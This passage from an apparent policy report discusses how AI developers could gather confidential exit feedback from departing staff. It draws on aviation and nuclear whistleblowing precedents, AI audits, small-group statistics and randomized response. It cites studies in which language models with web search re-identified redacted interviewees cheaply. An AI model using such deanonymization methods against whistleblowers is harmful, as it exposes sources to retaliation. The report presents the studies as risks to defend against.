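5. NASA promptly sends urgent hazards to the FAA without the identities, and publishes regular reports of its wider findings.

The FAA promises not to seek the identities of people who file reports and may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of crime or accident. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend her certificate if she reported the incident to NASA within ten days. This immunity applies only if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if she had no other violation in the previous five years.

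NASA could not have offered this immunity, because the FAA imposes the penalties. Similarly, the outside body collecting exit feedback can protect Petra's identity, but only her employer can waive its rights against her. The employer could also offer its own immunity by promising not to pursue her for an honest mistake. Petra may have helped prepare the model for its early use, and this promise would make it easier for her to describe the episode.

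The FAA pays for the system that NASA runs, so a collector can be independent of its funder. But NASA is a large public agency that would survive losing this work, whereas a small consultancy might not survive losing its one big client.

The FAA states that NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality. That would be an impressive record over more than 45 years, but the FAA is one of the programme's sponsors. The FAA also reasoned that anonymity would bring in more reports, which is plausible, but it does not compare the number of reports with and without NASA's involvement.

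Deleting company names works in aviation because many airlines use the same airports and aircraft, so a warning about a confusing runway is useful to all of them. Petra's account concerns one developer's decision, and nobody could investigate it without knowing which developer. An outside body for AI would therefore have to produce two reports, one for the company's board that omits only what identifies Petra, and one for the public with only general findings.

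The outside body would also need to be as open as NASA about the exceptions to confidentiality. NASA tells people in advance that its promise does not cover accidents or crimes, and asks them not to send reports of either. A departing researcher should likewise know before she gives feedback which answers the body would pass on with her name.

### Exit interviews and an outside overseer at nuclear plants

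Some nuclear plants have employee concerns programmes, which let workers report problems without going through their supervisors. The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) recommends that plants also consider exit interviews and surveys, because these can reveal concerns that people were not comfortable raising while they worked there. It suggests offering to tell leavers how the plant resolved their concerns.

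The NRC's advice on exit interviews is voluntary. It is informed opinion based on inspections of troubled plants, reviews of successful ones and discussions with people in the industry, and it does not measure what exit interviews achieve. It also does not require an outsider to conduct them. In a separate passage, the NRC recommends surveys by organisations "independent of the groups being surveyed", which could include another department of the same company.

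At Millstone the NRC went much further. The owner's internal studies since 1991 had repeatedly found that managers tended to punish people who raised concerns, but the owner had not acted effectively on the recommendations. The plant's three reactors were already shut down. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1996) made an outside overseer one of the conditions for restarting them, on these terms:

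- The NRC had to approve both the overseer and its plan, and none of the overseer's members could have previously been directly involved in the activities they would oversee.
- The overseer had free access to the site and the power to investigate alleged harassment.
- It reported to the company and the NRC at the same time, at least every quarter, and the company had to respond to each recommendation.
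- If a worker brought it a safety concern, it first encouraged her to tell the company, then the NRC. If she would tell neither, it forwarded the concern to the NRC itself.
- It had to protect workers' identities, but could not withhold them from the NRC.

The overseer, Little Harbor Consultants, soon found evidence that its work was needed. Lochbaum cites a 1997 report by the firm in which 11% of the workforce said they knew colleagues who would not take concerns to the plant's programme. An exit survey could also ask about colleagues, which lets people describe fear without admitting to it themselves.

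In January 1999 the NRC's staff recommended ending the oversight. In *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, Travers (1999) reported that the overwhelming majority of employees were now willing to raise concerns and that complaints to the NRC had fallen substantially in the previous few months. He judged Little Harbor to have been suitably independent and critical of the company.

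It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the overseer. The company had also retrained its managers and rebuilt its concerns programme, and it could not restart its reactors until it had satisfied the NRC. An AI developer that hires an outsider voluntarily faces no such pressure. Lochbaum argues that this pressure was essential, because the plant owners he studied already had all the NRC's information and more, but did not act on it until the NRC intervened.

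Little Harbor's contract barred it from working for the owner's group for 12 months after the oversight ended, so that it would have no reason to write flattering reports in the hope of future business. By the end of 1998, the owner wanted to change this term and keep using Little Harbor for periodic assessments. The NRC's staff did not object, partly because local people trusted Little Harbor. That was sensible for Millstone, but a future overseer who expects the same leniency will have a reason to please the company it oversees.

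### Surveys and reviews of AI developers

AIWI and Coventry University have applied part of this approach to AI with an anonymous survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core survey takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes about ten. It asks whether people are aware of concerns they could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how concerns are evaluated and which channels exist. People can skip any question, including the one about their employer. AIWI advises them to use a personal device and a private network, and stores any contact details separately from the answers. Coventry's ethics board approved the structure and questions.

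An anonymous survey needs to keep out impostors. AIWI recruits in ways that give it an early indication of who is responding, and it asks simple questions that only someone working inside these companies should be able to answer. It also looks for contradictory answers and unusual patterns in how people move through the form. These checks should exclude casual pranksters, but a former employee or a well-briefed friend might pass.

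The checks also complicate the promise of anonymity. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection", yet says elsewhere that it monitors "metadata on survey completion". AIWI may mean that it records timings but not IP addresses. A worried employee who reads both statements could reasonably abandon the survey. An exact list of what the software records would reassure her.

AIWI has promised a report on the results, but it would reveal little about departures because the survey is for current employees. Petra could take part during her notice period, but not after her last day on a strict reading of the invitation. The survey is also mainly about how easy it is to raise a concern, so her account of the unfinished tests would fit better in AIWI's alternative, an encrypted interview.

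Compliance reviews would get closer to the events themselves. An outside reviewer checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and by 2025 Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews. *Third-party compliance reviews* cites earlier research suggesting that employees may tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management. But it also expects many to censor themselves, for several reasons:

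- They fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, or doubt that anything will change.
- They want to protect their pay. Experimental research suggests that people may be dishonest as a group when they share a reward, and a rise in the company's value could act as one.
- They worry about the law. A review that reveals the company knew of a possible harm and did nothing could later help to prove negligence, and staff may also fear breaching their own contracts.

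The proposed remedies include anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and a clear explanation of what staff may share, all of which would also help departing staff. Another proposal, paying bonuses for compliance, might discourage people from speaking up, because an employee who revealed a skipped test could cost her colleagues their bonus.

The design of the review also matters. A "minimalist" review uses high-level sources such as organisation charts, board minutes and interviews with senior executives. Only the more demanding versions add interviews with other staff. A company could therefore truthfully announce an independent review even if the reviewers never spoke to a researcher like Petra.

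*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits, which would check a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against relevant standards. Auditors would receive confidential material, including governance records and staff interviews, in proportion to the audit's scope and the confidence it aims to provide. The proposal has four levels of assurance, and auditors would rely more on what the company tells them at the lower ones. At the highest level they could rule out serious deception, but Brundage and colleagues say that level is not yet feasible.

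Former employees would be useful to such auditors because the company has less influence over what they say. But if the company chooses the interviewees, it may pick people who left on good terms. An auditor could avoid this by asking for a list of everyone who left in the past year and choosing from it at random. Several of the paper's contributors work at organisations that might conduct these audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more audits taking place. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, which would restrain their organisations too.

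It is unclear whether any AI developer uses an outside body to collect exit feedback. A developer could have a private arrangement with a consultancy, but departing staff and the public cannot rely on terms they have never seen.

### What the agreement should contain

The company and the outside body should settle the following terms before they invite anyone to answer. Each leaver should receive a copy.

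1. **A written waiver that covers the interview.** The company should sign it and address it to the leaver, because she may be unable to enforce a promise made only to the outside body. It could read: "You may tell the interviewer anything you believe is relevant to safety. This will not breach any agreement with us or affect your shares, your right to sell them or your reference." It should also cover later follow-up interviews. The company cannot waive other people's rights, such as those of a customer whose secrets Petra learned.

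2. **Rules for trade secrets and security-sensitive facts.** As with an internal form, Petra should report only that a weakness exists and leave the details for a secure channel, which in this case only named specialists should be able to read. Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of an audit team could examine the most sensitive material on site under a strict NDA. The outside body, not the company, should decide whether a fact is relevant to safety, or the company could label anything embarrassing a trade secret.

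3. **A ban on seeking identities.** The company should promise not to ask who gave an answer and not to search access records or compare writing styles to find out. The ban should apply to its contractors and security team, and the board should hear of any breach. The agreement also has to list the exceptions, such as an immediate danger to life.

4. **A procedure for court orders.** If someone demands Petra's answers, the body should tell her promptly where the law allows and challenge a demand that is too broad. The company should promise not to seek them for use against her. The body should delete names on a fixed schedule, but it may have to stop deleting once it expects a lawsuit.

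5. **A route to the board and, if necessary, a regulator.** As at Millstone, the body should send its findings to management and to those who supervise management at the same time. For an AI developer that means a board committee, which should have a deadline for replying to each recommendation. If it misses the deadline on a serious hazard, the body should be free to tell a regulator. It should ask Petra first if her account could identify her, except in the emergencies listed in the agreement.

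6. **A right to publish totals.** These should include how many people the body invited, how many answered and how many reported a safety concern. The company could have two weeks to correct factual errors, but no power to delay or veto publication. Without this right, the company could publish only the good years.

7. **A complete list of leavers.** The company should give the body contact details for everyone who leaves, including contractors and people it has dismissed. The body can check the list against payroll totals.

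8. **Protection from pressure over money.** A board committee should hire the body for a fixed term of several years, and the company should not be able to end the contract because it dislikes a finding. The body should do no other paid work for the company during that term or for 12 months afterwards.

### Objections from companies and staff

A company may fear that an outside body will leak the feedback. *Third-party compliance reviews* cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. That count leaves out contracts that caused no incident, so it does not show how risky any one contract is. The risk also depends on what the outside body receives. The paper rates staff interviews as less confidential than test results, system logs or a model's weights, and an exit interviewer needs none of these to record that a team did not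 finish its tests. Limiting who can read the answers and logging each access would reduce the risk further.

The cost is modest for a large developer. Suppose 30 people leave in a year and each interview takes four hours, including preparation and writing up. At $400 an hour, the interviews would cost $48,000. Setting up the system and paying a technical specialist could easily double that, and executives and lawyers would also need to spend time on the agreement. A company with ten employees may find this excessive, but several small developers could share one body and one standard agreement.

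Loss of context is a more serious difficulty. Petra might report that her team had not finished a test, unaware that another team had replaced it with a better one. An outsider is less likely than a colleague to know this. The technical specialist can ask her more questions, and the company should be able to respond to the factual claims before the body reports to the board. Brundage and colleagues propose the same for audits, where companies could correct factual errors but not put undue pressure on the conclusions. But an outside interviewer may also question an explanation that everyone inside takes for granted.

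Leavers have more reason to worry that the body will depend on the company that pays it. *Third-party compliance reviews* warns that auditors want to keep large clients and may therefore be too positive, and that this pressure may be strongest for small firms. Auditors' wish to protect their reputation gives them a reason to be honest, but customers cannot easily judge a firm whose reports are secret. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, observe waiting periods when they move between auditing and industry, and use standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

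AI developers could each pay into a common fund according to their size, and an independent board could choose who collects the exit feedback. No single company could then dismiss the collector over a bad report. The developers together could still cut the budget, so the fund would need several years' money in advance or a contribution from a government or foundation.

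## Protecting identities and reading results from small groups

Even if an outside body keeps Petra's name out of everything it sends to her former employer, her manager may still recognise her. In an invented example, 30 people left the company in a year, and the outside body reports that one of them said a team had not finished testing a model when the company started using it in the spring. The manager can rule out the 18 who were not researchers. Only four of the other 12 tested models, and two of those had left by February. If one of the remaining two always writes "evals" and the other always writes "tests", he can identify Petra from the word quoted in the report.

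### Why deleting names fails

People who report wrongdoing anonymously run the same risk. *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024) warns that the content of a disclosure and its distinctive writing style can identify the source. According to *StegoStylo* (2026), a paper on identifying authors by their style, linguistic habits persist across topics and even after a writer tries to disguise them.

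Language models have made it cheap to identify people from details in their interviews. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting certain details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that discussed published work. Using widely available models with web search, Li linked six of the 24 to particular publications. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. In several cases, the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out details that identified the scientist only in combination. This is awkward for exit feedback, because follow-up questions are also what make a live interview useful. Anthropic told Li that the scientists had agreed to the release of raw transcripts, and called its redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy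 safeguard".

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested their system on 33 of the same interviews. It named 11 scientists, and they judged nine of the matches correct but could not fully verify them. In a larger test, they removed direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News and correctly identified 67% of the users. These users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to identify than people who take care to stay anonymous.

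A company trying to identify who wrote an exit answer has an easier task than these researchers, who searched the whole web, because it has a short list of leavers and years of each person's messages. Automatically deleting more words would not solve the problem. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) found in *A False Sense of Privacy* that a commercial tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74% of the information in a medical dataset. A method that added random noise protected the information better but made the text much less useful.

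The outside body should therefore treat a full answer as identifying, even without a name on it, and let very few people read it. Before passing anything on, it can ask the leaver, "Who could tell that this came from you?" The leaver usually knows better than the interviewer which details only two people could have known.

### The subtraction problem

Totals can expose people too, when readers compare two reports that would each be harmless alone. In an invented example, the outside body reports in September that 5 of 12 leavers had a safety concern. Petra then leaves, and the October report gives 6 of 13. Anyone who knows that she was the only new leaver can tell that she reported a concern. A figure of 5 of 13 would have revealed that she had not.

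The same arithmetic works between teams. Suppose a company publishes 9 concerns among all 40 leavers and 8 among the 37 who worked outside the testing team, but withholds the testing team's figure because only three people left that team. A reader can subtract and find one concern among the three. Each of the two who did not report it can then narrow the source to two people.

To prevent this, the outside body can refuse to release any total that differs from an earlier one by fewer than a fixed number of people, say ten. It needs to keep a list of every figure it has given out, including those on board slides and in quick replies to managers, because a single email saying "we're up to six now" would defeat the rule.

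### Four ways to release less

A minimum group size is the simplest protection. With a minimum of ten, nobody outside the collecting body sees a result for fewer than ten leavers. The rule still fails when everyone gives the same answer, because "ten of ten" reveals what each of them said. In that case, the body should say only that most people reported a concern. A minimum also delays results from small teams. A team of six that loses two people a year will take five years to reach ten leavers, and some of the riskiest work at an AI developer may happen in teams of that size.

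It is also uncertain how much such measures increase candour. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, surveyed 2,245 workers at two Bangladeshi clothing factories by phone. Interviewers did not ask some workers, chosen at random, which team they worked in or who supervised them. This did not significantly increase reports of harassment, perhaps because workers assumed that a caller who had their phone number could find out their team anyway. Omitting these questions also prevents the employer from learning whether a few managers cause most of the harassment.

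Pooling results over a longer period addresses the subtraction problem. If the outside body publishes one figure a year, the 5 of 12 and the 6 of 13 never appear. The next year's figure must cover only new leavers, and enough of them to protect their identities. However, the company can no longer see changes quickly. If it starts cutting tests short in March, the directors may not see the first sign until the following January. The company also cannot tell whether a policy introduced mid-year made any difference.

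Paraphrasing hides a person's writing style and unnecessary detail. Petra might write, "Our evals were maybe half done when they pushed it to the code-review fleet, and honestly nobody blinked." The body could turn this into "A team had not finished its safety tests when the company began using a model internally." This is much safer, but it leaves out how far the tests had got and how colleagues reacted. A paraphrase should at least show whether the person saw something or heard about it, because directors need that to judge the evidence. Petra should approve the wording, and the body should keep the original in case an investigator later disputes what she meant.

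Delaying a report's release makes it harder to link to a particular departure. If the body waits six months, several more people may have left, so the manager has more possible sources to consider. Delay suits annual statistics, but not a warning about a model that is still running.

### Randomized response

Each of those methods protects an answer after the leaver has given it. In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner proposed a way to protect it as she gives it. Each respondent belonged to group A or group B and spun a spinner marked A and B out of the interviewer's sight. They then said only "yes" or "no" to whether it pointed to their own group. The interviewer knew how often the spinner landed on each letter, so he could estimate the size of each group from all the answers without knowing which letter any respondent had spun.

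A later version is easier to explain to a nervous leaver. van der Heijden, Frank and colleagues, in *Some regression procedures for randomized response data*, describe it with two dice and credit it to Boruch (1971). An exit survey could use a single die. The question might be "Do you know of a safety test that the company skipped?" The leaver rolls the die privately and follows these rules:

- on a 1, she says "yes", whatever the truth;
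- on a 6, she says "no", whatever the truth;
- on a 2, 3, 4 or 5, she answers truthfully.

Let π be the true share of leavers who know of a skipped test. Two-thirds of people answer truthfully, and a share π of those say "yes". Another sixth say "yes" because they rolled a 1. So:

Expected share of "yes" answers = (2/3)π + 1/6

In an invented example, 9 of 20 leavers say "yes", which is 45%. Subtracting 1/6 leaves 28.3%, and dividing that by 2/3 gives an estimate of 42.5% for π.

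The estimate is very rough. Its standard error, which is how far chance typically moves an estimate from the true value, is √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 20) ÷ (2/3), or nearly 17 percentage points. If the leavers had answered directly and honestly, and the share were the same, it would be √(0.425 × 0.575 ÷ 20), or about 11 points. A range of two standard errors either side of the estimate runs from about 9% to 76% with the die, and from about 20% to 65% with direct answers. The randomized survey would need about 46 leavers instead of 20 to be as precise as the direct one.

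These figures apply if the 20 people are a random sample from a larger group. Warner showed that the uncertainty has two parts, one from sampling people and one from the randomizing device. If the 20 are everyone who left, and the company wants to know only about them, honest direct answers would have no sampling error, but randomized answers would still have an error of about 12.5 points from the die.

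In return for this loss, a "yes" no longer proves anything about the person who gave it. If 10% of leavers know of a skipped test, a "yes" from Petra raises the chance that she knows of one to about 36%. But if the share is 42.5%, her "yes" raises the chance to 79%, which gives her little protection. Statisticians call such figures "revealing probabilities", according to *Respondent privacy and estimation efficiency in randomized response surveys* (2013). Anyone designing a survey should calculate them for a range of plausible shares before promising people that their answers are deniable.

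The method is worth using only if direct questions would produce many false denials. Warner compared it with direct questioning by combining chance error with the bias that concealment causes. On that measure, with 20 leavers and a true share of 42.5%, the die method does better only if fewer than about 70% of people with something to report would admit it when asked directly. The calculation assumes that everyone follows the die.

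Van der Heijden and colleagues note that some people answer "no" when the dice require a "yes", because they don't want to admit to something they have not done. The estimate then comes out too low. It can even fall below zero, as it would if only 2 of 20 leavers said "yes", in which case the best estimate is zero. Even with 1,760 respondents, their example on breaches of disability benefit rules in the Netherlands gave an estimate of 3% for one question, with a range from 0.4% to 5.2%.

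Disobedience is a bigger problem inside organisations, as Boudreau and colleagues explain. If frightened employees always say "no", managers will conclude that any "yes" is genuine, and the die will no longer protect anyone. In theory, randomized response should therefore work no better than a direct question where people fear retaliation. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) tested this in the laboratory and found that the method did better than the theory predicted. Their 2019 working paper still concluded that organisations could not rely on it systematically. This may partly explain why *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) found surprisingly few applications half a century after Warner's paper.

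The alternative is "hard garbling", in which the survey software itself records some answers as "yes". Boudreau and colleagues switched about two answers in ten and told workers about it. Compared with direct questioning, reports of physical harassment rose to nearly four times the original 1.5%, reports of sexual harassment rose almost as steeply from 1.8%, and reports of threatening behaviour rose by 45% from 9.9%. These are large effects from a real workplace, but factory workers describing their own harassment may respond differently from researchers describing a skipped test.

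Software can also choose exactly 4 of 20 forms to record as "yes", whereas the number of forced "yes" answers varies with a die and might be one or six. If the 20 are everyone who left, fixing the number would cut the error in the example from about 12.5 points to about 6. This method gives slightly less protection if the data leak, and leavers have to trust that the software actually switches some answers.

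Both methods work for counting, but neither can collect the details needed to fix a hazard, because a question such as "Which model was it, and who approved its use?" cannot be answered at random. Once Petra names the model, she loses her deniability. The company also cannot investigate each "yes", since about three of the nine in the example come from people who rolled a 1. A randomized question can show how common something is, such as contracts that still stop people from speaking. Anyone who wants the company to act on a particular event needs a separate, confidential way to describe it.

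### Missing and guarded answers

Leavers who never return the form cause more error than any die. In an invented example, a company asks 60 leavers whether they had a safety concern. Thirty respond, and nine of them report one. The resulting 30% rate holds for all 60 only if the people who did not respond resemble those who did. The table shows the rate under other assumptions.

| Were respondents candid? | Non-respondents with a concern | Total with a concern | Share of all 60 |
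|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 9 | 15% |
| Yes | The same share as respondents | 18 | 30% |
| Yes | All 30 | 39 | 65% |
| Only half of those with a concern admitted it | All 30 | 48 | 80% |

If respondents were candid, the true share lies between 15% and 65%, whatever the 30 non-respondents think. The 80% limit assumes that 18 respondents had a concern but exactly half of them admitted it, and that every non-respondent had one too. All four rows assume that nobody reported a concern they did not have. If two of the nine respondents who reported a concern had misunderstood the question, the lowest possible share would drop from 15% to 12%.

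The extremes are unlikely, and nobody should report 80% as an estimate. But the survey cannot show where in the range the true figure lies, because people may have ignored the form out of boredom or fear. Assuming that only half of people are candid is not especially pessimistic. If the garbled reports in the Bangladeshi factories were complete, direct questions had picked up about a quarter of the physical harassment and about two-thirds of the threats. The follow-up after six to twelve months can help a company estimate its own figure.

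A larger company with the same response rate would not get a narrower range. If 300 of 600 leavers responded and 90 reported a concern, the limits would still be 15% and 65%, assuming candid answers. The gap between the limits always equals the share of people who did not answer, so only more answers can narrow it. If the outside body telephones the 30 people who did not answer at the smaller company, reaches 20 of them and hears four more concerns, the range narrows to 22–38%. Those calls are likely to be a better use of money than a longer questionnaire.

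The range also helps with comparisons between years. Suppose that the next year the company again has 60 leavers and 30 responses, but only six people report a concern. The share of respondents reporting a concern has fallen from 30% to 20%, but the possible range for all leavers has only moved from 15–65% to 10–60%. Because these ranges overlap, the company cannot claim an improvement. A careful statement would give all three numbers, such as "We asked 60 people, 30 answered and six reported a concern", so that readers can calculate the percentage and the range themselves.

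### When a single report is enough

Petra's account of the unfinished tests would be one report among 30 leavers, or 3%. If the company's usage logs and test records confirm her account, it does not matter that the other 29 had nothing to report. A director who sees only the percentage may conclude that the company has little to worry about, because the figure measures how common a worry is and leaves out the details needed to check whether something happened.

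Some organisations wait for a second complaint before they act, partly to avoid choosing between one person's word and another's. Boudreau and colleagues' estimates suggest that this rule would miss most affected teams. Only 8% of teams with at least one victim of sexual harassment had a second victim, and for threatening behaviour the figure was 17%. More people probably know about a skipped test than about a private incident of harassment, but few of them will leave the lab in the same year.

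Checking a report can expose the person who made it. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) describes an employee who confides in an independent auditor, who soon afterwards investigates her employer. The company never sees the report, but it knows about the investigation and can guess who talked if only a few people had the information. Richter and Kusner consider the problem particularly acute at AI developers, where staff and contractors are likely to notice many risks before anyone outside does.

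Richter and Kusner's remedy is to make the choice of audits partly random. Simply auditing a random team some of the time works badly. Suppose there are ten teams and the auditor promises that no single report will change the chance of any pattern of audits by more than ten percentage points. Richter and Kusner proved that this simple method then picks the team with the most reports at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% by pure chance. They do better by adding random noise to a running count of reports about each team and auditing the team with the highest result. This second method clearly beat the simple one in their simulations, and it works best when one team attracts many more reports than the rest.

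That helps with a pattern of complaints, but much less with Petra's. Under the same promise, her report could raise the chance of an audit of her team by at most ten points, because hiding one report means hardly reacting to it. A specific hazard needs a check that would have happened without her, or that at least looks as if it would. An investigator can go about it like this:

1. **Agree the plan with the source.** The interviewer should ask Petra what records would confirm her account, who else knew and which details would identify her. She may prefer to wait until a colleague has also left, or she may not mind if people guess.
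2. **Check more than the event she described.** The investigator can request the date of first use and the date of the last completed test for every model that the company used internally that year. In an invented example with 14 models, the request itself does not reveal which one prompted it.
3. **Make such checks routine.** If the company compares these dates every quarter, a check in October does not point to someone who left in September. The schedule has to exist before the report arrives, and the investigator should not suddenly bring the next check forward.
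4. **Ask other people open questions.** "Which models did we use before their tests were complete?" gives a witness the chance to mention the event unprompted. "Did your manager approve the spring model at half-finished tests?" tells the witness what somebody has already said.
5. **Write the finding from the records.** The board can read that logs show a model in use nine weeks before its tests ended. It doesn't need to know that a leaver prompted the search, and the finding is stronger because it does not depend on her credibility.

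If the model is still running, there may be no time for this. The company can make Petra harder to identify by suspending every model with incomplete tests, which is also safer. The interviewer should warn her before the suspension. Someone may still connect the suspension with her departure, and she will then need the company's written promise not to retaliate, because anonymity will no longer protect her.

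Sometimes the investigator can't confirm or refute a report because the logs are incomplete or someone has deleted them. The investigator should then record the report as unconfirmed rather than false, and keep it in case another leaver describes the same event. A second account adds much more if that person saw the event herself, because two people who heard the story from the same colleague count as one source.
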